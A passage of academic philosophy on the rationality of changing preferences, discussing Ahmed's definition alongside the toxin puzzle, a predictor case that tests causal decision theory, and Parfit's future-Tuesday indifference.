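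The woman in the toxin puzzle is in a similar position. Suppose the scanner is perfect and anyone who intends to drink will do so. She can then get both a million dollars and a day of illness, or neither. She would choose both, but she will get neither while she keeps her present preferences. If Ahmed's definition applies here, it counts against her original pattern of choices, not against changing it.

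Ahmed's main definition doesn't strictly apply, because it covers only decisions whose outcome depends entirely on the agent's own choices, though he extends it to uncertainty in an appendix. He does tentatively discuss a similar case, in which an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in one of the boxes. If the predictor expected her to take a box, he put the money in the other one. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a coin to decide which box to put it in.

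Causal decision theory never recommends the envelope, because at least one of the boxes has a 50% or better chance of containing the $100. But it does recommend committing to the envelope before the prediction if possible, because with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, someone who will take a box can expect only $10. Ahmed thinks this mismatch is a problem for causal decision theory. MacIntosh would see the case as another PCS, in which the agent should come to prefer the envelope before the prediction.

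Ahmed's definition allows her to take the envelope once her preferences have changed, and allows the other woman to drink the toxin once she prefers to. He thinks a choice can be rational even if the person has no reason for it, as long as her choices don't frustrate her own ends. So he wouldn't call a new preference irrational merely because nothing else the person cares about supports it.

He considers whether two patterns of choice that are each acceptable can be irrational together. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but cares about pain on every other day and on a Tuesday once it arrives. The man expects 5 units of pain on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. The table shows two exchanges the man would accept.

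| | Pain on Tuesday | Pain on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 |
| After an exchange on Monday | 7 | 4 |
| After an exchange on Tuesday morning | 5.5 | 5.5 |

On Monday he happily accepts 2 more units of pain on Tuesday to avoid 1 on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning he cares equally about both days, so he has no objection to moving 1.5 units from Tuesday to Wednesday. He ends up with half a unit more pain on each day.

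Ahmed replies that this shows, at most, that the combination of the two patterns of concern is irrational. Someone who was always indifferent to Tuesday pain, even on Tuesdays, wouldn't lose out in this way. The same reply applies to the collector who pays a hypnotist to make him hate marbles and then to make him love them again. Loving marbles and hating them can each be rational, even though switching from one to the other and back costs him $2 and leaves him with no marbles.
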